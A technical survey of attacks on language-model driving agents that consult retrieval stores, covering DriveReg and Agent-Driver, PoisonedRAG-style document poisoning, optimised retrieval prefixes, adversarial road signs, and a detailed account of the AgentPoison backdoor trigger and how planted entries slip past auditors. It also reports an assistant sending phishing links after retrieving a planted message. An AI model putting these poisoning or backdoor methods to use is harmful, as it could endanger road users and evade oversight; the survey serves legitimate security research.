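# Security of language-model driving agents that rely on retrieved documents

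## How driving agents use retrieved documents

A driving agent uses a large language model, or a related model that also reads images, to choose or plan a vehicle's actions. Researchers began building experimental driving agents around 2023, hoping that a model with broad everyday knowledge would cope with situations that are rare in recorded driving. *A Language Agent for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Ye et al., 2023) gives the example of a ball that bounces into a quiet street. A human driver slows down because a child may follow the ball, while a system that reacts only to the objects it detects keeps going until it detects the child.

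A language model's general knowledge does not cover everything a driving agent needs. Traffic law varies by city and changes over time, and no model's training data includes what a particular passenger finds uncomfortable. Many driving agents therefore consult a retrieval store, a searchable collection of rules, past experiences or preferences, before they act. In this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system finds relevant text and adds it to the model's input before the model answers. An operator can then change how the agent drives by editing text, without retraining the model. This creates a security problem, because anyone else who can edit the text or influence which parts of it the search returns can also change how the agent drives.

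### From camera image to action

Most of these agents follow roughly the same sequence. Cameras and other sensors record the scene, and perception software or an image-reading model turns the recording into a written description of the lanes, signals, other road users and the vehicle's intended route. The agent uses this description, or a short summary of it, as a search query. An encoder, usually a much smaller neural network than the main model, converts the query into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The retriever compares the query's embedding with the precomputed embedding of each entry in the document store, ranks the entries by similarity, and returns the top k, where k is a small number that the designer fixes in advance. The agent adds these entries to the model's input, along with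 the scene description and its standing instructions. The model outputs an action or a path, and conventional control software converts that into steering, throttle and braking.

The ranking step needs a measure of closeness. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), who study attacks on agents with retrieval stores, describe a common arrangement in which one encoder handles both the query and the stored entries and the retriever compares them by cosine similarity. For a query embedding q and an entry embedding k, this is

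$$\text{sim}(q,k)=\frac{q\cdot k}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides by their lengths, so only their direction counts. A score of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the agent is approaching a crosswalk and the encoder gives its query the embedding (3, 4), which has length 5. The store holds three entries, each also of length 5:

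| Stored entry | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield to pedestrians at a crosswalk | (4, 3) | (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 | 0.96 |
| Turning right at a red light | (5, 0) | (3×5 + 4×0) / 25 | 0.60 |
| Resident parking permits | (−4, 3) | (3×(−4) + 4×3) / 25 | 0.00 |

With k = 2, the model receives the crosswalk rule and the red-light rule. With k = 3, it would also receive the parking rule, because the system returns the three highest-scoring entries even if some score poorly, unless the designer sets a minimum score. The ranking depends only on how closely each entry resembles the query, and does not account for whether the entry is true or who wrote it.

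Some document stores hold traffic rules, such as statutes, driving manuals and local regulations. Others hold past driving experiences, each describing a scene and the action or path that followed. When placed in the model's input, such an entry serves as an example to follow. Preference stores record how a particular driver, or drivers in general, want the car to behave. Designers can also combine these types. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) describes a single long-term memory that contains traffic rules, common sense and experience from earlier successful runs.

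### Traffic rules: DriveReg

*Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents DriveReg, an agent that looks up local traffic law before it judges a manoeuvre. Its document store for Boston contains the city's traffic rules, the Massachusetts General Laws, the state driver's manual, twelve state court cases about traffic violations and ten commonly accepted driving norms. The store therefore includes both binding law and advice, which the agent has to tell apart later.

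DriveReg takes the vehicle's camera images and a navigation intent (left, right or forward). An image-reading model first describes the general road layout, then examines more closely the signs, lane markings and road users that matter for the intended manoeuvre, and finally writes a short query.

The search runs in two passes. In the first, the system embeds every paragraph of the legal documents, uses the similarity-search library FAISS to find those closest to the query, and drops any that score below 0.28. Long legal paragraphs often contain several provisions, most of them irrelevant to the query, so the second pass splits the remaining paragraphs into sentences, embeds these with a lighter encoder and ranks them against the query again. Cai and colleagues set the number of results to five and ran a small test on 20 difficult Boston scenarios. The results included every rule the scenario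 called for in all 20 cases, compared with 60% of cases for BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method.

A language model (GPT-4o in the reported experiments) then judges the candidate actions. If the intent is to turn left, there are three candidates: turn left at the current speed, turn left while accelerating, or turn left while slowing down. The model first sets aside retrieved rules that do not fit the scene. It sorts the remainder into mandatory rules and safety guidelines, and gives each action two labels. The compliance label, l_c, is 1 if the action breaks no mandatory rule and 0 if it does. The safety label, l_s, is 1 only if the action respects the guidelines too. DriveReg outputs the actions that pass both:

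$$A^{*}=\{a\in A_{\text{cand}} : l_c(a)=1 \text{ and } l_s(a)=1\}$$

In one Boston scene, the vehicle approaches a crosswalk. The agent labels accelerating as compliant but unsafe and excludes it from its output, since the guidelines advise caution at crosswalks even when they are empty. In Singapore, the agent rejects a right turn at a red light as non-compliant, although many American cities allow it. The output may contain several actions, so a separate step must choose among them. When Cai and colleagues compared DriveReg with another agent that produces a single plan, they picked one of DriveReg's output actions at random.

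The test set contains 500 scenarios from Boston, Singapore and Los Angeles. Of these, 360 are only written descriptions, 120 for each city. The other 140 come from real driving and include front-camera images. Twenty of the written scenarios in each city are hard cases, with local peculiarities or three or more rules that apply at once, such as a school bus at an intersection where the signals have failed. Annotators marked each action as compliant or not and safe or not. Accuracy is the share of actions where the system's label matches theirs.

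On the hard cases, GPT-4o reached 86% compliance accuracy without retrieved rules and 95% with them. The full DriveReg system, which adds its own reasoning procedure, reached 99%, so nine of the thirteen points gained came with the retrieved rules. Safety accuracy rose less, from 88% to 94%. These cases were described in text, so errors of vision could not affect the results. On scenes from real driving, compliance accuracy rose from 86% to 94% in Boston, from 91% to 95% in Los Angeles and from 84% to 91% in Singapore. Cai and colleagues trace some of the remaining failures to perception, such as the system mistaking a solid lane marking for a broken one.

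Retrieved rules can be false or apply to a different situation. If the right rule can change the model's verdict, such a rule may be able to as well.

Slow reasoning limits what such an agent can do. Cai and colleagues report that the judging step took about two seconds per decision when the model wrote out detailed reasoning, and about one second when it gave only the labels. They give these as times for the reasoning component, so the figures may exclude the time spent describing the images and searching the store. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in a second. An agent this slow can decide whether to turn at the next junction, but faster software must respond to sudden hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

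Cai and colleagues also tested DriveReg on the streets of Los Angeles. A human drove the car while the system read the live scene and issued decisions that had no effect on the vehicle. The researchers report that it reliably retrieved relevant rules and reached safe, compliant decisions, with examples of a pedestrian crossing and an intersection that prohibits turning on red. Such a test can show that the software works with real sensors in real time, but not what would happen if the car followed the system's decisions, because the agent never had to respond to situations its own decisions had created.

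### Past experiences: Agent-Driver

Mao and colleagues built Agent-Driver, a system that consults records of earlier driving. Four neural networks detect objects, predict how they will move, estimate which parts of the road they will occupy, and read the map. More than twenty small functions convert the results into text. A language model, GPT-3.5 in the original experiments, selects which functions to call and receives only their output.

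Agent-Driver then uses its memory, which has two parts. One is a short, editable list of common-sense instructions, such as keeping a safe distance from the objects ahead. The other is the experience store, which Mao and colleagues filled from the training portion of nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded city driving. They saved the vehicle's surroundings at each moment and the path the human driver took next. Chen and colleagues, who used the published store in their experiments, reported that it holds about 23,000 experiences.

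The search again has two stages, but they differ from DriveReg's. The first uses numbers that describe the vehicle's current motion, its goal (left, right or forward) and its path over the last two seconds. The system multiplies these by the corresponding numbers for every stored scene, weights each group separately, and keeps the highest-scoring scenes. In the second stage, the language model reads written descriptions of those few scenes and picks the one most like the current scene. Mao and colleagues added this stage because they doubted that embedding similarity could handle the variety of real traffic.

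In one published example, the car is moving forward at about 0.9 metres per second and braking. The first stage returns three past scenes, and the model chooses the second, in which the human driver rolled forward less than three metres over the next three seconds and nearly stopped. The coordinates of the driver's path go into the planner's input "for your reference". In two other examples the best match is much weaker, with similarity scores of 0.77 and 0.45 for the chosen experience, and the agent used both.

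To plan, the language model first lists the objects that matter and what each might do, then selects one of 31 combinations of manoeuvre and speed change, such as "move forward with a deceleration". A second copy of the model, which Mao and colleagues trained further on human driving, writes the path as six pairs of coordinates covering three seconds. The system then checks this path against its estimate of occupied space. If the path passes too close to an obstacle, an optimisation routine moves it away from the obstacle while keeping it near the original path.

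Mao and colleagues tested how much the experience store contributes by removing parts of the system one at a time, in a version trained on a tenth of the data and with the final collision correction switched off. The average collision rate was 0.35% for the complete version, 0.42% without the experience store, and 0.37% without the common-sense list. Turning the collision correction back on lowered the complete version's rate to 0.23%, a larger change than either memory made. These tests were open-loop, meaning that the agent planned on recorded driving and its plan had no influence on what happened next. They show that genuine experiences help modestly, but they do not measure how far a bad experience could change the planned path.

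With all its training data, Agent-Driver had a collision rate of 0.21% on nuScenes, compared with 0.31% for the best earlier system under the same measure. In closed-loop tests in the CARLA driving simulator, where the agent's actions change the scene it then faces, it completed more of its routes (91%) than any rival, but its overall driving score was 57, below a conventional planner's 64. Mao and colleagues could not measure its response time accurately because the language model ran on OpenAI's servers.

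People can add new demonstrations to the experience store while the system is in use, which is meant to improve later decisions. Chen and colleagues attacked this store and showed that planted experiences could change the agent's actions.

### Variants of the experience store

Some agents write their own memories. The agent in *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) embeds a text description of the traffic, retrieves the most similar past cases along with the reasoning used in them, and adds both to the model's input. After a drive without incident, it saves a few of its decisions. After a collision, it asks the language model what went wrong and saves the corrected decision. Wen and colleagues started it with five hand-written memories and tested it in Highway-env, a simple closed-loop simulator of motorway traffic, where a full run lasts 30 decision steps. Without any memories, the agent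 typically crashed within five steps. With 40 in the store, the median run lasted more than 25 steps in every configuration that used them. The agent depends far more on retrieved text than Agent-Driver does, though it was tested in a far simpler environment. Because it writes its own corrections, a mistaken one can enter the store without anyone having read it. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* is more cautious and keeps its long-term memory read-only while the agent is reasoning.

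Retrieval does not require a language model. *RealDrive* (Ding, Veer et al., 2025) retrieves expert driving from similar scenes and feeds it to a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path. The first steps rely heavily on the retrieved example, and later steps rely increasingly on the current scene, until the final steps rely only on that scene. RealDrive is not a driving agent by the definition given at the start because it has no language model, but it has the same exposure to bad entries.

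RealDrive also ranks entries differently, by the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between embeddings. In the crosswalk example, an entry at (8, 6) would tie for first under cosine similarity, because it points in the same direction as (4, 3). Under Euclidean distance it would rank below the red-light rule, because it is 5.4 units from the query and the red-light rule is 4.5 units away. Someone who wants the search to retrieve a particular entry needs to know or guess which measure it uses. Ding and colleagues report that retrieval lowered the collision rate by 40% in open-loop tests on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion dataset.

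*MTRDrive* (2025) takes a forward-facing camera image and a text prompt. Before planning, its image-reading model searches a collection of past driving scenarios and can call other software for more information.

### Driver preferences

The person in the car usually supplies the query for a preference store. In *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024) fitted a 2019 Lexus with a model small enough to run on the car's own computer. When a user comments on a trip, the system saves the comment in that user's separate memory, along with the original instruction, a description of the scene and the settings it chose. The user's next spoken instruction serves as the search query, and the system gives the model the most similar earlier cases along with the camera image. The model then writes six numbers, three for the controller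 that manages speed and three for the one that manages steering, so the retrieved text helps set the controls of a moving car.

The experiment took place on a test track with a person in the driver's seat, ready to take over. On average, people took over in 6.67% of trips with the memory and 24.44% without it. Only three people took part in that comparison, so these percentages are rough estimates.

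*LLM4AD* (2024), which includes tests with a real vehicle, describes a system that stores each user's commands and feedback as plain text in the car's control unit. It updates this history after every trip and adds it to the model's input when the user gives a command.

Retrieved text has much less influence on the driving in *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The system finds the three stored example commands most similar to what the driver has just said. A language model uses them to classify the request as aggressive, normal or conservative, and Apollo, an open-source automated driving system, loads a prepared group of lane-change settings for that style. A corrupted example could make the car change lanes aggressively for a nervous passenger, but only within the prepared settings. Bi and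 colleagues tested the system only in simulation.

### State of deployment

As of late 2026, there is no good public evidence that any production vehicle lets retrieved text determine how it drives. The broadest recent review, *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), examined 42 groups of studies released up to 3 August 2026, covering traffic control and transport planning as well as driving. In 14 of them, the system observed the outcome of an action and changed a later decision because of it, the highest level of capability on the review's scale. Thirteen of those had got no further than interactive simulation, one had reached controlled real-world tests, and none was in routine use. Two gaps in the evidence matter for an agent that may be reading corrupted text. The review found no group of studies with substantial evidence on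 robustness and failure, and none that followed conflicting or uncertain information from its source to its effect on a decision.

Commercial self-driving services are already large. Waymo's robotaxis made more than 14 million trips in 2025 alone, according to *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The paper states that most autonomous vehicle models learn to drive from data and have no mechanism for encoding traffic law explicitly. Jian, Yu and colleagues have a system that retrieves law and derives driving requirements from it. In field tests, they used it in a vehicle to monitor compliance.

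This evidence is indirect. Sabir and colleagues mapped published research, but a manufacturer can add a retrieval store to a product without publishing a paper about it. Jian and colleagues describe the field in general and did not inspect each company's software. A production vehicle that uses retrieved text to drive may therefore exist without the public knowing.

In-car assistants differ from driving agents in where their output goes. An assistant may use the same search technique to explain a warning light or find a passage in the owner's manual, but its answer goes to a person, who can ignore it. Corrupted text produces a wrong answer in an assistant, but it can produce a wrong manoeuvre in a driving agent. A system with a voice interface can be either one. The Lexus that Cui and colleagues fitted out took spoken input from its passengers, much as an assistant does, and then changed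 its own speed and steering settings.

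## What an attacker must achieve to change a driving decision

To change how a car drives, an attacker must first get a false entry into the retrieval store. The retriever then has to return it at the right moment, since an entry about crosswalks has no effect on a motorway. The model has to act on the entry, even though the camera images and the other retrieved entries may contradict it. Finally, the rest of the vehicle has to carry out the action, which must pass any collision check between the model and the brakes.

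Let E stand for entry into the store, R for retrieval, M for the model acting on the text and V for the vehicle carrying out the action. The chance that the attack works is then

$$P(\text{harm})=P(E)\times P(R\mid E)\times P(M\mid E,R)\times P(V\mid E,R,M)$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor applies only to cases in which the earlier steps have succeeded. Harm here means that the vehicle does what the attacker wanted. Whether the vehicle injures anyone also depends on who is nearby.

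In an example with invented numbers, an attacker has a 50% chance of getting a false crosswalk rule into the store. The retriever returns the rule on 80% of approaches to a crosswalk, the model follows it 50% of the time, and the vehicle's own checks allow the resulting action 10% of the time. The attack's chance of succeeding on a single approach is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%.

However, the attacker has to get the text in only once. With the rule in the store, each approach has a 4% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success over 50 independent approaches is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%. The 50% chance of entry reduces that to about 44%. The true figure would be lower because real approaches are not independent, and a model that ignores the rule once will probably ignore it again. Even so, a small risk per trip matters when a whole fleet reads the same store, because it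 is repeated over many trips.

Combining success rates from different papers in this formula would be a mistake because each rate applies to one system. Most studies also measure one or two of the factors and assume the others.

### Who can write to the store

Entry is the factor that studies most often take for granted. Experiments usually begin with the false text already in place, so for vehicles, the claim that an attacker could put it there is supported mainly by argument. Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, trace possible routes through software updates, map servers, phone apps, stored preferences and radio messages from other vehicles. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) adds compromised cloud services, fake user profiles and third-party navigation software. It also includes an experiment in which a hostile command inserted into a driving model's prompt could override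 both the images and the model's structured reasoning. The experiment did not test whether any of the routes would deliver such a command.

| Who writes | Kind of store | Access an attacker needs | Support for the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule publisher | Traffic rules | Control of the published text, or of the copy the operator downloads | Argument, by analogy with public websites |
| Map or data supplier | Local rules and conditions | Control of the supplier's server, or a forged data feed | Argument |
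| Manufacturer's update system | Any | An insider, or a breach of the update servers | Argument |
| Fleet sharing experiences | Past experiences | Control of one contributing vehicle or its upload account | Tests of planted experiences, but only argument for the upload |
| Driver | Preferences | Time in the car, or the user's profile or phone app | Argument |
| The agent itself | Experiences it records | The ability to stage scenes that the agent will save | Argument |

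A false preference affects one driver's trips, while Eslami and Yu point out that a malicious update could reach an entire fleet. Digital signatures would not catch a false rule that the legitimate supplier had copied into an update.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that, on a conservative analysis, an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. This figure does not carry over to statutes, because official legal websites do not accept edits from the public. It is more relevant to a document store that takes driving advice from wikis or forums.

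The fleet route has the most experimental support, because Chen and colleagues planted experiences in Agent-Driver's store in their AgentPoison attack. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists two more attacks, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records in an agent's memory and affect its later planning or actions. An agent that writes its own memories, such as DiLu, might record a bad lesson if another driver repeatedly staged the same near miss, though this is still conjecture.

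Researchers have studied how to exploit the store far more than how to protect it. Of the 64 attack papers in Xu and colleagues' survey, 42 mainly study attacks that plant content before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers mainly study how to protect the store's integrity.

### Getting the planted text retrieved

How hard it is for an attacker to get a text retrieved depends on what they know about the retriever. With white-box access, the attacker has the encoder's internal parameters and can calculate how any change in wording would change a text's embedding. With black-box access, the attacker does not have these parameters, but researchers use the term for different situations. In Zou and colleagues' black-box setting, the attacker cannot even submit text to the encoder. Other studies also use the term when the attacker can send text to a commercial embedding service and read the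 embeddings it returns. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) classes this as grey-box.

If a manufacturer uses a publicly available encoder, anyone can download the same one and have white-box access to it. A private encoder that runs only on the car's computer exposes much less to attackers, at least until someone extracts it from a car.

Zou and colleagues first released PoisonedRAG in 2024, and it shaped most later work. It concerns question answering and covers two of the four conditions: the retriever must return the planted text, and the text must lead the model to the attacker's answer. Each planted text had two parts. A language model wrote one part, which presented the false answer as fact. The other part made the text resemble the target question. In the black-box version, this second part was the question itself. In the white-box version, an optimisation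 program swapped words to raise the similarity further.

The black-box attack planted five such texts per question among 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and Google's PaLM 2 model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. Both parts of the text contributed to this success. When the planted text was only the question, the retriever returned it every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer in just 3% of cases. The false statement alone succeeded in only 69% of cases because the retriever often missed it.

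The 97% figure comes from a set-up that was generous to the attacker. The system retrieved five texts and the attacker had planted five, so nearly all the retrieved texts were planted and the model rarely saw a correct passage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricted the attacker to one text per question and still reported better results than existing attacks.

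Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, also planted a single text. Their attacker cannot read the store and does not know the retriever's parameters, but can query the embedding service. The planted text consists of a payload d, which carries the attacker's instructions, and a short prefix x, whose only job is to get the payload retrieved. For a target query q and an encoder E, the attacker looks for the prefix that maximises

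$$s(x)=\text{sim}\big(E(q),\,E(x+d)\big)$$

where sim is cosine similarity and the plus sign joins the two pieces of text. The search starts by generating thousands of random prefixes and scoring them through the embedding service. It keeps the best fifth and makes the words in them more likely in the next round. After 30 rounds the prefix is usually a string of about ten word fragments with little meaning to a human reader. The whole search cost as little as $0.21 per target query.

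Chang, Bao and colleagues tested this on 11 public search collections, with 100 queries each, and counted a success when the planted text appeared among the top five results. On seven of the collections, a prefix of five to ten fragments succeeded for nearly every query. Two harder collections needed about 15 fragments, with success rates typically above 80%. Without a prefix, the retriever never returned the payload.

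How closely the genuine entries matched the query mattered, but the size of the collection made no visible difference. Planted text only has to match the query more closely than the lowest-ranked entry that would otherwise be retrieved. In the earlier crosswalk example, with k = 2, a planted entry would need a similarity above 0.60 to displace the red-light rule. If the store held several good crosswalk rules, it might need more than 0.90.

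Retrieving a planted message did not guarantee that the model would follow its instructions. In tests on an email assistant that used GPT-4o, the retriever returned the planted message every time. The assistant then sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92% of trials, but ran a malicious program in only 4%. When several GPT-4o agents divided up the work, they ran the program in 72% of trials. Chang, Bao and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted another agent and never saw the original message. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the exact rates matter less than how much they differed between tasks when retrieval was the same.

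This attack would be harder against a driving agent, because the attacker has to optimise against a known query and a driving agent writes a new one for each scene. Rewording the query lowered retrieval by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and optimising against several wordings at once removed that loss. But two wordings of an office question probably differ less than two descriptions of a junction, one at noon and one in the rain at night.

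The attacker also needs a good idea of which encoder the car uses. A prefix built for one small open model worked in only 10% of cases against OpenAI's encoder, although prefixes built on OpenAI's encoder worked in an average of 74% of cases across the models tested.

Chang, Bao and colleagues did not test systems that rank their results a second time, as both DriveReg and Agent-Driver do. DriveReg's second pass splits paragraphs into sentences, so a prefix would stop helping the false rule unless the attacker fitted both into one sentence. Agent-Driver's first search compares motion data rather than text, so an attacker would have to plant plausible motion data before the wording mattered.

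### More correct text weakens the attack

The amount of competing text matters a great deal. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks and 7 defences on five question-answering datasets. They also made two larger versions of each dataset by adding more passages that contained the correct answer. The standard system retrieved five passages and used GPT-4o-mini to answer.

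The table gives the share of target questions that received the attacker's answer on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries.

| Attack | Original dataset | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64% | 15% | 5% |
| Planted instructions, black-box | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| Strongest variant from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | 88% | 50% | 20% |

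PoisonedRAG scored 62% here against 97% in the original paper, a gap that Zhang and colleagues attribute to different language-model settings. The fall across each row is more informative. Part of it came from retrieval, where the score for black-box PoisonedRAG texts dropped from 0.96 to 0.48 and then to 0.19 (1 is perfect). But at the medium size the retriever still returned a good share of the planted texts, and the attack worked in only 11% of cases. The model also saw several correct passages and mostly followed those.

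A store of past driving may already have protection against a planted document, because it can hold hundreds of records of similar approaches to a junction, which would compete with the planted one for retrieval. A store of traffic law usually lacks this protection, since one provision may be the only text that covers a local exception, and a planted rule on that subject would face little competition. Copying the statute ten times would crowd the results with correct text, but it would not help if the attacker could alter the source of all ten copies.

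Most of the seven defences did little against targeted false answers. Two filters that look for statistically unusual text left PoisonedRAG's 62% success rate almost unchanged. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the model uses retrieved text, performed best. It held every attack to a success rate of 6% or less on the original Natural Questions, but Zhang and colleagues judge that it gives only partial protection across the whole benchmark. None of these figures comes from driving, but some come from agents that retrieve stored examples to plan their next steps, and those agents were also highly vulnerable.

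### Changing the query with text on signs

An attacker who cannot write to the store may still be able to change what the agent looks up. In DriveReg, an image-reading model generates the search query from the scene. If misleading text on a sign gets into the query, the query's embedding changes and the retriever may return different entries. These could include a planted entry or a genuine rule that does not apply. A genuine rule is already in the store, so the attacker does not need to add it.

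The published experiments test whether sign text changes the chosen action, so its effect on a retrieval query can only be inferred. *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography* (2024) reported small-scale tests with altered text in road images and warned about text on signs, the backs of vehicles and billboards. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues optimised both the wording and the colours of a sign to work across many views of a scene.

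On driving images that were not used to optimise them, the signs made a GPT-4o driving agent choose the attacker's action in 82% of cases, compared with 2% without a sign. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate rose from 33% to 51%. The signs were also printed and photographed from a small robot car with another vehicle blocking its way. GPT-4o gave the command to drive on in 88% of cases when the sign was on the blocking vehicle and in 93% when it stood to one side, up from 4%. One of its explanations mentioned that the car might hit something but still relied on the sign.

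A sign's appearance affected whether the attack worked. In one example, a sign failed in one set of colours but worked with the same word in another. The attacker in these tests knows the agent's standing instructions and can query the model beforehand, which an ordinary passer-by could not do.

Chang, Xue and colleagues found much weaker effects in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026). Most of the seven models they tested could read text overlaid on an image more than 80% of the time, yet many ignored it when planning. In the image-editing tests, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text but also followed only 4% of the helpful warnings. These measurements come mainly from image editing and household object handling, and the paper uses driving as an illustration.

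The difference between the studies probably comes from the model's task. Chang, Xue and colleagues gave the model a user's instruction that conflicted with the text in the image. Burbano and colleagues asked which action the vehicle should take, so no instruction conflicted with the sign. Writing a retrieval query seems closer to the second case, because the model has to describe what it sees, including signs. Even if the planner tends to ignore sign text, that offers no protection once the text has influenced the search. A designer also cannot tell the model to disregard all signs, because a notice to turn before a roadblock may be the most important thing in the scene.

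### What the attacker may want

Security researchers usually classify attacks by whether they damage integrity (the system does the wrong thing), availability (it stops working) or confidentiality (it leaks information). Attacks on driving decisions damage integrity or availability. It helps to divide them further by the attacker's aim, because the aim affects the last factor in the formula, the chance that the vehicle carries out the action.

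An unsafe manoeuvre, such as accelerating into an occupied crosswalk, is the hardest to cause because safeguards such as Agent-Driver's collision correction can block it. Eslami and Yu propose a fixed, rule-based check between the agent and the controls, with limits on acceleration and distance to other objects. An illegal manoeuvre can easily stay within these limits. For example, a car that turns on red at an empty junction in Singapore breaks the law without coming near anyone. Eslami and Yu would include legal compliance in their check, but the check would then need a trustworthy copy of the law too.

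Unnecessary stops are even harder to block. Braking is the standard response to uncertainty, so a safety check will rarely overrule it, and an attacker can exploit this caution to make a car stop in a fast lane. The attacker could also hold a vehicle at a chosen spot or, if several cars retrieve from the same document store, stop them together to block a street.

Loss of service means the agent produces no usable decision, or produces one too late. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, planted instructions to refuse made the system decline to answer 85% of target questions on the original Natural Questions dataset, but only 3% on the medium expansion. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies how text in the scene can make a robot's model reason excessively. Delay alone can matter on the road, because an agent already as slow as DriveReg might decide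 to turn only after the car had passed the junction.

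## Planted driving experiences activated by a trigger phrase

In the main direct test of retrieval poisoning on a driving agent, *AGENTPOISON* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues planted entries in Agent-Driver's experience store and searched for a short trigger phrase that would make the retriever return those entries. This backdoor is meant to make the agent stop suddenly when the trigger appears in its query and drive as usual otherwise, so that an operator who tests the car notices nothing.

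The attacker can add a few entries to the store and has white-box access to the encoder, but does not retrain any model. Chen and colleagues justify the assumption that an attacker can add entries by pointing to stores hosted by an outside company or filled from unverified public text.

Each stored experience has a key, which is the scene description that the retriever searches, and a value, which holds the reasoning and the driving decision. The key of a planted entry is an ordinary scene description with the trigger added. Let q be a query, x the trigger, and q⊕x the query with the trigger inserted. If a_m is the attacker's target action and a_b the correct one, the attacker wants both of these probabilities to be high while the planted entries are in the store:

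$$\Pr[\text{agent}(q\oplus x)=a_m]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr[\text{agent}(q)=a_b]$$

### Four objectives for the trigger

These probabilities are hard to optimise directly because changing one word of the trigger changes both which entries the retriever returns and how the model responds to them. Chen and colleagues replaced the probabilities with four quantities, each better when lower, that a program can calculate for any candidate phrase using a sample Q of ordinary queries.

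The uniqueness loss measures how far the phrase moves queries away from normal ones. A standard clustering method groups the embeddings of the genuine entries and finds the centres of the groups, c₁ to c_N. The loss is the average distance from the triggered queries to these centres, with a minus sign so that a larger distance gives a lower loss:

$$L_{\text{uni}}(x)=-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-c_n\rVert$$

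Distance alone is not enough, because the phrase could push different queries in different directions. The compactness loss is the average distance between each triggered query and the mean of all of them, written Ē(x):

$$L_{\text{cpt}}(x)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-\bar{E}(x)\rVert$$

An invented two-dimensional example shows why the attack needs both. Suppose the genuine entries form two groups, centred at (3, 4) and (4, 3), and the attacker tries two phrases on the same two queries.

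| Phrase | Embeddings of the two triggered queries | Uniqueness loss | Compactness loss | Similarity between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −4) and (4, −3) | −7.04 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| B | (3, −4) and (−3, 4) | −7.04 | 5.00 | −1.00 |

Both phrases move the queries equally far from the genuine entries. If the attacker uses phrase A and plants an entry with the key embedding (4, −3), a live query at (3, −4) has a similarity of 0.96 to that entry, compared with 0 and −0.28 to the two centres. With phrase B, the planted entry is at (−3, 4) and has a similarity of −1 to the same live query, so the retriever returns genuine entries instead.

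The target loss checks that the model obeys the planted entries once it has them. It is the average probability that the model gives to the target action, again with a minus sign:

$$L_{\text{tar}}(x)=-\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}p\big(a_m\mid q\oplus x,\ \text{retrieved entries}\big)$$

The coherence loss keeps the text natural. A small language model, GPT-2, reads the triggered query and gives a probability to each word fragment w_i in view of the fragments before it. Text that GPT-2 finds surprising has a high loss:

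$$L_{\text{coh}}(x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

The complete problem treats the first two as the goal and the last two as limits:

$$\min_x\; L_{\text{uni}}(x)+\lambda L_{\text{cpt}}(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{tar}}(x)\le\eta_{\text{tar}},\;\; L_{\text{coh}}(x)\le\eta_{\text{coh}}$$

λ sets the weight of compactness relative to uniqueness. The published value of η_tar is 0.8. Because the target loss as written is never positive, the 0.8 presumably means the model should give the target action a probability of at least 0.8.

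The search begins with a phrase that a language model wrote to suit the task. At each step, the program picks a random fragment of the phrase and lists 500 possible replacements using the encoder's gradients, which estimate how each substitution would change the loss. It samples 100 of these, favouring those that read naturally, and discards any that make the target action less likely unless they satisfy the limit. It keeps the best remaining replacement and repeats the process. The attacker needs the encoder's internal parameters to compute the gradients.

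### Genuine stops as planted entries

An attacker could take a scene in which the driver kept going, change the recorded decision to a sudden stop and add the trigger. Chen and colleagues found that such altered examples work but are easy to detect, because the recorded decision no longer fits the scene. For Agent-Driver, they instead used scenes in which stopping was the correct decision, and added only the trigger.

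Everything a planted entry records about the traffic is true, so a reviewer who compares the decision with the scene, or with the path the human driver took, finds nothing wrong. The harm comes from a pattern across entries, in which the trigger phrase always appears with a stop, and the model copies that association. Only 20 entries are planted, so an auditor who read 230 randomly chosen entries, 1% of the store, would have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one.

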